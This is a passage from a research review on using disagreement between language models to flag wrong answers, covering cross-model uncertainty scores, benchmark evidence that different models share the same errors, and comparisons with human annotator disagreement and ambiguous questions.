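The total score had a higher average AUROC than the baseline on every task. The gains were largest on HotpotQA (0.15), on CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage (0.14), and on German-to-English translation (0.13). They were smaller on school arithmetic, questions about scientific papers, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gains to the variety of acceptable answers, although different models could easily share popular misconceptions.

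Used by itself, the epistemic score left more errors among the accepted answers than the aleatoric score did on seven of the ten tasks, averaged over all levels of coverage. The total score left the fewest on all ten. To rank answers by risk, it is therefore better to compare them directly with other models' answers, without subtracting the model's own variation.

The score with the better AUROC did not always produce more accurate accepted answers. When the researchers set aside the 20% of TruthfulQA answers with the highest uncertainty scores, accuracy on the accepted answers was 73.0% with the total score and 75.0% with the aleatoric score. On TriviaQA, accuracy was slightly higher with the total score (70.2% against 69.0%).

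Larger commercial models also benefited. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An AUROC of 0.58 means that a wrong answer from Claude would have a higher score than a right one only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Why the signal depends on how much the models overlap

Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement worked best on tasks where the models' correct answers overlapped most, which they call redundancy. They also measured complementarity, the accuracy that would be gained over the best single model by always picking whichever model was right. Across the tasks, the epistemic score's AUROC fell as complementarity rose, with a correlation of −0.72.

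Suppose five models answer the same question. If all of them can handle it, their right answers match and the warning score is low. If none of them can, they guess differently and the score is high. In both cases, the score separates right answers from wrong ones. But if only one model can handle the question, its right answer will differ from the other four and get a high warning score.

Translation and CoQA were close to the first situation, with every model above 90% accuracy. XSum, the summarisation test, was furthest from it. Acceptable summaries vary, and the models also did well on different articles, so disagreement was often unrelated to error.

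The choice of a second model matters for the same reason. *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026) studies models that label the words in users' requests, and uses a second model to decide which outputs to send to a person. The best predictor of how much a candidate would help was its accuracy on the main model's errors, not its overall accuracy. This is compatible with the result on redundancy. A good second model disagrees with the main model when the main model is wrong and agrees otherwise.

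### Using a second model's probabilities

Gorbett and Jana compute two measures that don't require the second model to write an answer. Cross-model perplexity is high when the second model gives the first model's answer a low probability. Cross-model entropy is the entropy of the second model's next-token predictions, averaged over the tokens of that answer. It measures how unsure the second model is about what should come next, regardless of which token the first model wrote there.

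Perplexity can be high when entropy is low, and vice versa. In the earlier example, the first model answers "1942" instead of 1941. If the year is a single token and the second model gives 1941 a probability of 98% and 1942 a probability of 2%, the perplexity is 50 but the entropy is only 0.10. If the second model instead gives 1942 and three other years 25% each, the perplexity falls to 4 and the entropy rises to 1.39. High perplexity indicates that the second model favours a different answer, while high entropy indicates that it has no clear favourite.

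Cross-model perplexity was most useful on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, where it beat the first model's own entropy in 12 of 15 pairs of models and averaged 0.73 against 0.59. Its advantage was smaller on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, at 0.62 against 0.58. On TriviaQA without a source text, the first model's own entropy did best, at 0.78, compared with 0.75 for cross-model perplexity and 0.74 for cross-model entropy. With a source text, cross-model entropy was slightly ahead of the first model's own entropy, at 0.74 against 0.73.

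Gorbett and Jana also compared their scores with methods that require more computation. The table gives average AUROCs for pairs in which the second model's accuracy was more than five percentage points higher than the first's.

| Warning score | MMLU | TriviaQA with source text | TriviaQA without | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's verdict on the answer | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
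| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| First model's semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Whether the second model's own answer differs | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Having the second model answer the question itself and comparing the two answers outperformed both of the new scores on every test. This takes more computation, because the second model has to write an answer instead of only reading one. But it requires no access to probabilities, and it is what people do when they ask two chatbots the same question.

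The 0.90 on GSM8K probably overstates what a typical user would see. In several pairs, the second model was Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 90% of the problems, while the first solved only 24% or 37%. Comparing answers with a much more accurate model is close to checking them against an answer key. Two wrong answers are also less likely to match by chance on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number, than on a multiple-choice test with four options.

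The second model does not always have to be stronger. Across the MMLU pairs, the success of cross-model perplexity was unrelated to the accuracy gap between the models, and models of similar size from different developers gave some of the best results. On TriviaQA, a more accurate second model did help. The worst result came from using Qwen2.5-7B to check Mistral-7B, when the two models' accuracies were within one percentage point of each other. Cross-model perplexity scored 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85. The second model was at least as accurate as the first in every pair, so these results do not cover weaker models checking stronger ones.

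### When to consult a second model

Xue and colleagues point out that checking a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one adds ten times the computation. To reduce this, they proposed querying the second model only when the first model's answers are moderately consistent. Their method takes ten answers to each question from the first model. If nearly all of them agree, it accepts the result, and if they differ widely, it flags an error. Otherwise, it collects ten answers from the second model and compares them with the first model's.

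Hamidieh and colleagues object that this rule skips the answers for which a second model is most informative. They divided answers from all their tasks into three equal groups by how much each model's own samples varied. The epistemic score separated right from wrong answers best in the most consistent group, and less well as variation increased. When a model's own samples differ, that variation is already a warning, so comparing it with a second model adds less.

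The results of Xue and colleagues offer only limited support for consulting a second model on only some questions. They tested 20 pairs of older Llama, Mixtral and Merlinite models on three question-answering datasets. Consulting Llama-3-70B as the second model raised the AUROC by at most 0.07 to 0.10 on average. Keeping 95% of that gain required consulting it on 72% to 87% of questions, and keeping 70% required consulting it on 40% to 49%.

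Consulting a second model too often can also make results worse. When the second model was weaker than the first, Xue and colleagues got the best results by consulting it on an intermediate share of questions, and detection got worse beyond that. *GroundCascade* (2026) reports a similar problem in locating buttons and other elements on a computer screen. On one benchmark, the system lost six correct answers when it called a second model on every request it would otherwise have settled early. Choosing requests selectively gave larger gains than choosing them at random. The second model could change the final answer in that system, so an unnecessary consultation could do more harm than a false alarm.

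Whether to check the first model's consistent answers with a second model depends largely on how often those answers are wrong. Suppose the second model contradicts 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 2% of 1,000 consistent answers are wrong, it will contradict 116 answers, of which 18 are wrong. If 48% are wrong, as with GPT-4.1 on GPQA, it will contradict 484, of which 432 are wrong. Skipping consistent answers makes sense when 2% are wrong, but when 48% are wrong it would miss most of the errors. A user can estimate this error rate by marking a sample of the first model's consistent answers on similar questions.

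The second model must also be accurate enough to help. In a simulation on GPQA, Ding used low self-consistency to decide when to pass a question from a cheaper model to a more expensive one. The best version of this rule reached 36% accuracy, below the 40% from using GPT-4.1 mini for every question. The rule sent hard questions to GPT-4.1, which cost more but was no more accurate.

Checking every disputed answer would also take a lot of work. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared pairs of leading models that each scored above 60% and found that the models in a pair disagreed on 17% to 32% of GPQA questions.

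### Tests on models released in 2026

Few studies test whether disagreement predicts wrong answers in models released in 2026. The most direct test, *CUSP* (Yu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), used questions that combine text and images. Its six commercial models included Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers formed all 20 possible panels of three, took ten samples from each model, and grouped the answers by meaning. Their two warning scores were the entropy of the pooled answers and the part of that entropy due to differences between models, known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. These scores correspond to total and epistemic uncertainty, the same division that applies to averaged predictions.

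The divergence had an average AUROC of 0.82 for the commercial panels, higher than majority-vote disagreement or the entropy of the most consistent model. This is the best evidence so far that disagreement between recent commercial systems can predict errors. However, the 20 panels all draw on the same six models, so they are not independent tests. The commercial models also averaged only 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for a group of large open models, which is surprising and makes it harder to generalise from the test.

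For other groups of models, the pooled entropy was instead the best score, with an AUROC of 0.91 for large open models and 0.76 for small ones. When Yu and colleagues enlarged the panels of small models from two to eight, the AUROC of the pooled entropy rose from 0.76 to 0.84, while that of the divergence fell from 0.71 to 0.59. They explain that the divergence measures conflict between models, not error. A large panel of weak models will often contain some conflict even when its most common answer is right.

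The signal was weaker when the models were parts of a larger system. Yu and colleagues had three small models describe an image over several rounds to a coordinating model, which then answered a question about the image. Uncertainty among the three predicted the coordinator's errors with an AUROC of at most 0.62. The coordinator could still reason badly even when the descriptions agreed.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested agreement as a way to choose the right answer. Qwen3-235B produced 12 candidate answers to each question, and Liu compared choosing its most common answer with choosing the one favoured by a panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The panel raised accuracy from 65.4% to 72.6% on 674 olympiad problems. On GPQA, the rise from 33.3% to 35.9% was not statistically significant.

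Liu found that agreement among repeated samples from one model could be a better guide to whether the chosen answer was right than agreement among a panel of models, even when the panel's answers were more accurate. Hamidieh and colleagues, by contrast, found that comparisons between models gave the better warning, so the advantage may depend on the models and the task.

Newer models still make confident errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both gave consistent but wrong answers at a rate of about 5% under repeated sampling. Such errors persisted when the questions were reworded, at rates of 5.3% and 6.4%. Comparing answers with a second model will also miss some errors. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 agreed on wrong statements more often than expected by chance on all three datasets tested.

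## Benchmark measurements of different models making the same mistakes

Agreement between two systems would rule out error only if they never gave the same wrong answer. Researchers test this by running many models on the same benchmark and examining the questions that two or more of them get wrong. The results depend heavily on which questions they count. Suppose at least one of two models is wrong on 200 questions, both are wrong on 100 of those, and they give the same wrong answer on 60. Their wrong answers match on 60% of the questions both get wrong, but on only 30% of the questions at least one gets wrong. Tieman and Markou (2026) show in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that the second rate always equals the first multiplied by the share of the questions at least one model gets wrong that both get wrong, which is 50% here. Disagreement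 would reveal an error on the other 140 questions.

### How often two models choose the same wrong option

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. The one from HELM, a Stanford University project that also tests commercial models, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the study measured how often both chose the same option on questions they both got wrong. The last column of the table gives shared errors as a proportion of all questions, which Gorbett and colleagues quote from the same study.

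| Leaderboard | Same option when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong choices | Pairs above that level | Same wrong option, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% | 97.5% | 9.2% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% | 100% | 17.7% |

The random figure is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while HELM's have four. Shared errors are still more common on Hugging Face because models get the same question wrong much more often, on roughly 42% of questions against 15% on HELM. If two models are both right on 70% of questions and give the same wrong answer on another 9.2%, the HELM figure, then about 12% of the answers they agree on are wrong.

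Tieman and Markou tested 38 models from 20 providers on ten benchmarks and found that two models' wrong answers matched up to 3.2 times as often as random choice would predict. Some matches beyond chance are expected because some wrong options are more plausible than others. They therefore also compared each pair with how often other models' wrong answers to the same questions matched, and still found more shared errors than expected. Whatever the cause, models' agreement on an answer is not evidence that it is right if they would all tend to choose it even if it were wrong.

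Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong option about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. On Hugging Face, the difference was about 5 points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure of similarity. It also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthens the trend.

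Shared errors can still become rarer as models improve. Suppose two models are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, or 10% of all questions. If they improve until both are wrong on only 5% but give the same wrong answer on 80% of those, they share errors on 4% of all questions. An answer they agree on is then more likely to be right, but disagreement reveals only 20% of the cases where both are wrong, down from 50%. Kim and colleagues caution that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth and better models may choose them for that reason.

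Some errors that models seem to share are really mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) analysed the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more than 12,000 questions. Every pair of models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would predict, and all 37 missed the same 160 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer that the key marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, so they cannot explain most of the overlap.

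Newer models also often make the same mistakes in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 87% is for groups of varying size, so it is not directly comparable with the 60% for pairs on HELM.

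The Colombian questions included only five that all 15 models got wrong, and some of those were poor tests. One required a government resolution missing from the prompt, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a contested legal doctrine. The other two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, and the models tended to choose a concrete option instead. This tendency looks like a real shared weakness, and comparing more models would not have exposed it.

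### What shared errors do to a majority vote

A majority vote of the 15 models answered 84.3% of the Colombian questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail on the same questions.

That conclusion is too strong for a user who does not know which model is best. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was about 75%. It also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same weight as two models with less than 60% accuracy, so correlated errors were probably not the only reason the vote was less accurate than the best model.

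Tests on smaller panels also suggest that unequal accuracy is part of the problem. Chen formed all 455 possible panels of three from 15 models and compared each panel's vote with its best member. The vote was 10 percentage points less accurate on average on MMLU-Pro, and 2 points less accurate on a mix of easier tests. When Chen used models of similar accuracy, combining answers from three different models was 2.7 points more accurate on average than combining three answers from the best one. This gain varied with how Chen divided the samples, and it was not statistically significant on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

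### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen also measured the all-wrong rate, which counts questions that all the models got wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. The full set of 67 models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and small open models. All 67 took both mathematics tests, while 18 took the programming test and 52 took the multiple-choice version of GPQA.

| Test | Format | Missed by every model | All-wrong rate | 95% confidence interval |
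|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Worked answer | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| MATH-Hard | Worked answer | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | Program | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

The intervals are wide because there were few questions that every model missed. The 5.2% on MATH-500, for example, is based on only 17 of 330 problems. Using fewer models cannot lower the rate on the same questions, because any three of the 67 models would all miss at least those 17 problems, or 5.2%.

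The two GPQA results show the effect of format most clearly. Chen removed the answer options from 79 questions and asked the models to write an answer. At least one model had answered each question correctly when given the options. When the models had to write their own answers, they all failed on the same ten questions, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. A panel of five language models marked the written answers and mostly agreed, but some of the recorded failures could be marking errors.

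It is unlikely that every model will miss a multiple-choice question, because a model that does not know the answer may still guess it. If 52 models each guessed independently and at random among four options, all of them would miss a question about once in three million times. Even if a tempting wrong option cut each model's chance of being right to 5%, all 52 would miss the question only about 7% of the time. The options may also help a model recognise an answer it could not have produced without them.

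Two models that both get a free-response question wrong can give different answers, and a user comparing them would see the conflict. The 12.7% is therefore an upper limit on how often all the models could have agreed on a wrong answer. On multiple-choice GPQA, two models could still have chosen the same wrong option despite the result of 0 out of 130, because one correct answer among 52 is enough to keep a question out of the count.

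### False claims that two models both accept

When two models wrongly judge whether the same claim is true, their answers always match. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters on such judgments. They counted a claim as accepted if the model's probability of answering "yes" exceeded a threshold, which they adjusted because many of the models said yes too readily. For the typical pair of models, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, depending on the dataset, in tests of whether one sentence follows from another, yes/no questions about a passage, and whether a film review is positive. On simple factual statements, the share was below 3%.

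Those percentages depend on the share of claims that are false, which was half in this test. On average, pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims. If they also both accepted 80% of the true ones, about 14% of the claims they both accepted would be false. That share would drop to about 2% if only one claim in ten were false. The models also had to give a verdict in a single token with any reasoning mode turned off, so models that reason before answering may do better.

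When two models both accept a claim and its opposite, they share an error that can be detected without an answer key. Counting these cases gives the consistency floor, a lower bound on the share of jointly accepted claims that are false, which ranged from 2% to 11%. To find more of the shared errors, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' internal activations. It ranked jointly accepted claims by how likely they were to be false, with an average AUROC of 0.82 when trained and tested on the same dataset and about 0.65 on new datasets.

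On the simple factual statements, checking the 10% of jointly accepted claims that a detector ranked riskiest found 78% of the shared errors when the detector was trained on similar statements, but only 38% when it was trained on other datasets. In 67 of 428 tests on new datasets, the detector ranked claims worse than chance, so using it could have steered reviewers away from the errors.

Activations from one model worked as well as activations from both, which suggests that the detector picks up signs of each model's own mistakes rather than anything specific to shared ones. A shared error may therefore be detectable even when the models' answers don't reveal it, but only by someone with access to the activations.

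### Whether models from different developers err independently

People often choose systems from different developers hoping that their mistakes will differ. Models from the same developer do tend to share more errors. In *HalluScore* (2026), a test of factual questions, two Qwen models had a 70% overlap in the questions they answered with false information, and two DeepSeek models had a 66% overlap. GPT-5's overlap with other models was often below 35%, but it also gave fewer false answers, which could account for part of the difference.

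Using models from different developers reduces the overlap in their multiple-choice errors only a little. After accounting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often than two from different companies, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. When two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong on HELM, they still chose the same option about 60% of the time. Chen found that errors were only slightly less correlated across model families than within them, at 0.38 against 0.40 on MMLU-Pro and 0.46 against 0.53 on the mix of easier tests.

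A company's name can also be a poor guide to where a model comes from. On HELM, one model from Google and one from Writer, a company that sells AI writing tools, chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how model family affects shared errors, using two types of probe, which are classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether it treats a claim as true. With the first type, the average error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted was only slightly lower for models from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With the second type, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, but the share of false claims accepted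 by both probes was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

Correlation has such a small effect because it accounts for only about half of the shared errors. The rest is chance overlap, which choosing another family does not reduce. Two of the five families also had only one model each, and those models' below-average accuracy raised the rate across families. Without them, the first type of probe still gave 9.8% and 8.9%, and the second gave 8.4% in both cases. When the researchers also compared only models of similar size, the differences in correlation were no longer statistically significant.

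Individual pairs of models varied far more, sharing errors on 0.5% to 29% of false claims. A user would therefore learn more from testing a specific pair on questions with known answers than from checking who developed the models. These figures come from the models' activations, not their written answers, but the leaderboard results also show only a modest benefit from using models from different companies.

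Manrique and colleagues suggest that capability affects how similarly models answer more than developer does. When they grouped models by how often they chose the same option, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, their measure includes questions that both models answered correctly, so two highly accurate models will look similar even if they make completely different mistakes.

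Tieman and Markou propose choosing models by how differently they write. They collected each model's responses to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a file compressor, since two texts with similar structure take up less space when compressed together. They then corrected for the responses' length and the characters used. Models with less similar responses shared fewer wrong answers on the ten benchmarks, even after accounting for accuracy and for how similar the responses were in meaning, but the relationship was modest (correlation −0.22).

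With majority voting, five-model panels chosen for diversity by this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 correct for panels of similar accuracy. Choosing panels this way requires no answer key, but it removed only about one in ten wrong answers. When at least four of the five models had to agree, the diverse panels answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered.

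### Why confident errors can still differ between models

Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors, which seems to conflict with the much higher rates above. Much of the gap could come from differences in what the researchers counted. Suppose one model is consistently wrong on 100 questions, and a second model is wrong on 40 of them. If their wrong answers match on 60% of those 40, as on HELM, they share 24 errors. If the second model repeats its answer consistently in 40% of those 24 cases, about 10 shared self-consistent errors remain. The overlap would then be 60% by Kim and colleagues' measure and about 10% by Tan and colleagues' measure.

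The 9.6% also comes from free-text questions, on which wrong answers match less often. But some kinds of free-text error overlap a great deal. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined Rust code that referred to nonexistent software components. Of the invented modules, 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other inventions. The study suggests that models get the same modules wrong because of shared gaps in their training data, while the other errors depend more on context.

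Models' forecasting errors overlap heavily, even without any answer options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, so correlated errors do not necessarily mean that the models share a false belief.

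The choice of models also matters. Llama-3.1-70B has five times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-14B and may have known many of the answers that the smaller model got wrong. Tan and colleagues tried several second models to help detect confident errors by Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter second model with one of at least 70 billion raised the AUROC by about 0.03, while switching to a similar-sized model from a different developer raised it by about 0.01. They tested this on one set of science questions with older models.

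## Comparisons with human judgement, including questions with no single right answer

Researchers need many human answers to each item, not just an answer key, to interpret disagreement among AI systems on questions where people also disagree. Kohli used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each pair of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). If AI systems split on the same items as people, their disagreement could be a sign that a question has more than one defensible answer.

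### Whether AI judges split where people do

Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They labelled 1,000 items, a third drawn from the items with the most human agreement and a third from those with the least. Kohli counted the most common human label as the right answer. By that standard, the individual judges were right on 64% to 72% of items, and their majority vote was right on 72.0%.

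| Split among the nine judges | Items | Majority vote right |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 319 | 90.9% |
| 8 to 1 | 178 | 78.7% |
| 7 to 2 | 132 | 62.9% |
| 6 to 3 | 144 | 64.6% |
| 5 to 4 | 116 | 46.6% |

The other 111 items split three ways. The majority was wrong on 36.9% of all 681 disputed items, compared with 9% of undisputed items, so disagreement did signal a higher risk of error. The risk was only slightly higher with a single dissenter, but five-to-four majorities were wrong more often than right. Kohli's simulation of independent judges had predicted that such majorities would be right 72% of the time.

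The panel's disagreement was only weakly correlated with human disagreement. The rank correlation between the entropy of the nine votes and the entropy of the 100 human labels was 0.30, where 1 would mean both ranked the items identically. A unanimous panel is therefore poor evidence that people would agree.

Kohli also measured how far the panel's distribution of votes was from the human one on each item. If 60 of 100 people choose "neutral" and all nine judges do, the distance is 0.40, because 40% of the panel's votes would have to change to match the human split. The average distance was 0.19 on the third of items where people agreed most and 0.35 on the third where they agreed least. Kohli interprets this as the judges settling on one label where people are divided. Part of the increase comes from the panel's small size, since nine people picked at random would also match the split of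 100 less closely on divided items.

The nine judges' votes were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. Independent judges with the same error rates on items of similar difficulty would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, 22 percentage points higher than the real panel's.

### Limits of a human majority as the right answer

The most popular human label records the most common reading of two sentences, but other readings may be defensible. On 28 items across three of Kohli's datasets, two labels tied for first place, and an arbitrary detail of the software determined which one was recorded. Switching all 28 to the other label changed the panel's accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. But near-ties raise the same problem, because a judge that chooses "contradiction" counts as wrong even if 49 people chose it and 51 chose "neutral".

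All nine judges missed the majority label on 51 items. Of these, 36 came from the third of items on which people were most divided and only 5 from the third on which they agreed most. Some of these errors are better described as minority readings, since on average 35% of people had given the same answer as the panel, and on 22 of the items no label had received half the human votes.

A majority of annotators can also share a misconception, and their label will then look as secure as any other. Annotators' labels are a good standard for questions about how people understand a sentence, but a poor one for factual questions such as whether vitamin D prevents fractures.

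But ambiguity alone does not explain the judges' shared errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli also tested the judges on RewardBench, where they choose the better of two replies and each item has a fixed answer. The panel had even fewer effective votes there.

| Dataset | Effective votes, nine AI judges | Effective votes, ten simulated people | AI panel's accuracy | Best single AI judge | Predicted for independent AI judges |
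|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 5.79 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 2.35 | 4.78 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 2.48 | 4.03 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | – | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with people assumes that annotators are interchangeable. Kohli did not have ten people who had each labelled every item, so the simulation drew ten of each item's 100 labels at random. It cannot show how a particular group of ten, each with consistent habits, would have behaved. The simulated group also had one more member than the AI panel, but this matters little because the 5.79 would fall to about 5.5 with nine people.

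People's higher number of effective votes supports only the claim that their departures from the majority label overlap less than those of AI judges. It does not mean that people judge better, because an annotator who clicks carelessly makes errors that are independent of everyone else's, which raises the number without adding any insight.

Changing how the judges worked made little difference. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature (the randomness of the output) all left the main panel at 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the figure to 1.94 and accuracy to 69.2%. Using only the best judge from each family gave 1.93 effective votes. The two most strongly correlated judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

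More sophisticated ways of combining the votes also helped little. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised accuracy on the main test from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error patterns from the votes alone, lowered it to 70.7%. Across the four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method, which accounted for the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel less accurate on AlphaNLI.

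No single judge was best throughout. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on the main test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench.

### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

When a question has several acceptable answers, varied answers are a weaker sign of error. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" Both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are acceptable, so a model that alternates between them may have all the knowledge it needs. The study tested six uncertainty scores on five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. High uncertainty went with high error rates on unambiguous questions, but on ambiguous ones the error rate was similar whether uncertainty was high or low.

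The study's remedy uses three small predictors. The first is trained on questions labelled as ambiguous or unambiguous, and estimates the probability that a question is ambiguous from the uncertainty scores of the model's sampled answers. The other two predict errors, one for ambiguous questions and one for unambiguous ones. The final prediction is an average of these two, weighted by the estimated probability of ambiguity, so a 70% probability gives the error predictor for ambiguous questions 70% of the weight. A simpler version uses one error predictor and adjusts its score in proportion to the estimated ambiguity.

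In one example, a model gave varied answers to "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" The game has 256 levels, but its difficulty stops rising after level 21, and the dataset accepts both numbers. An error predictor based on semantic entropy alone estimated the chance of error at 73.8%. The simpler version of the new method estimated it at almost zero.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues measured the benefit with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if the score chooses which answers to reject no better than chance and 1 if it ranks every wrong answer ahead of every right one. For Qwen3-14B, the weighted method raised the ratio for semantic entropy from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA, a dataset with many ambiguous questions. On TriviaQA, where about 16% of questions are ambiguous, the ratio rose from 0.64 to 0.76. When the predictor already had all six uncertainty scores, the gains were much smaller,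 from 0.555 to 0.571 on AmbigQA and from 0.787 to 0.795 on TriviaQA.

The method separates ambiguity from ignorance imperfectly. Its ambiguity estimates had an AUROC of about 0.7 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. It gave the Pac-Man question a 53% probability of being ambiguous and "How many lines are there in a sonnet?" a 44% probability, although the sonnet question has one right answer. Yet these estimates often improved error prediction at least as much as the true labels did. The researchers think this is because a probability carries more information than a yes/no label. Alternatively, the first predictor may partly detect difficulty, which would help predict errors whether or not the question was ambiguous.

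Gains on a third dataset are harder to interpret. It contains yes/no questions on which the evidence conflicts, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", and for these it counts either answer as correct, even if the reply leaves out half the evidence.

All these tests used repeated answers from one model, but the same difficulty applies to panels of models. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues that disagreement among several models is guaranteed to track missing knowledge only when the question itself contributes no uncertainty.

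### Agreement on open-ended questions

Models can also agree on a question that has many good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated texts. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe the same phone cases. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

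Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated texts set too low a baseline for similarity, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Using responses from 43 of the original models, they found that pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lower end of the range that Jiang and colleagues report for similarity between models is therefore about what we would expect from two answers with different ideas.

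Some of the effect remains despite this objection. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs of responses from the same model in the original study. Schaeffer and colleagues also do not dispute that the metaphors were concentrated. A river appeared in 90% of the original responses to the time prompt, and in 80.5% of those from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Three responses drawn at random from the newer set would all contain a river about half the time (0.805³ = 52%). Getting the same metaphor in all three would be no reason to think it was the best.

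Neither study shows that models are less varied than people, because neither has a usable set of human answers. The river is an ancient metaphor, and people might choose it as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses online but suspected that most submissions came from language models.

The models' responses already included alternatives to the river, and different instructions could bring them out more often. Across twelve topics, the most common idea made up 48% of the responses that a labelling model could classify. Asking for startling imagery, or for something most models would not write, lowered this share to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. When a user wants variety, changing the request may help more than adding another model.

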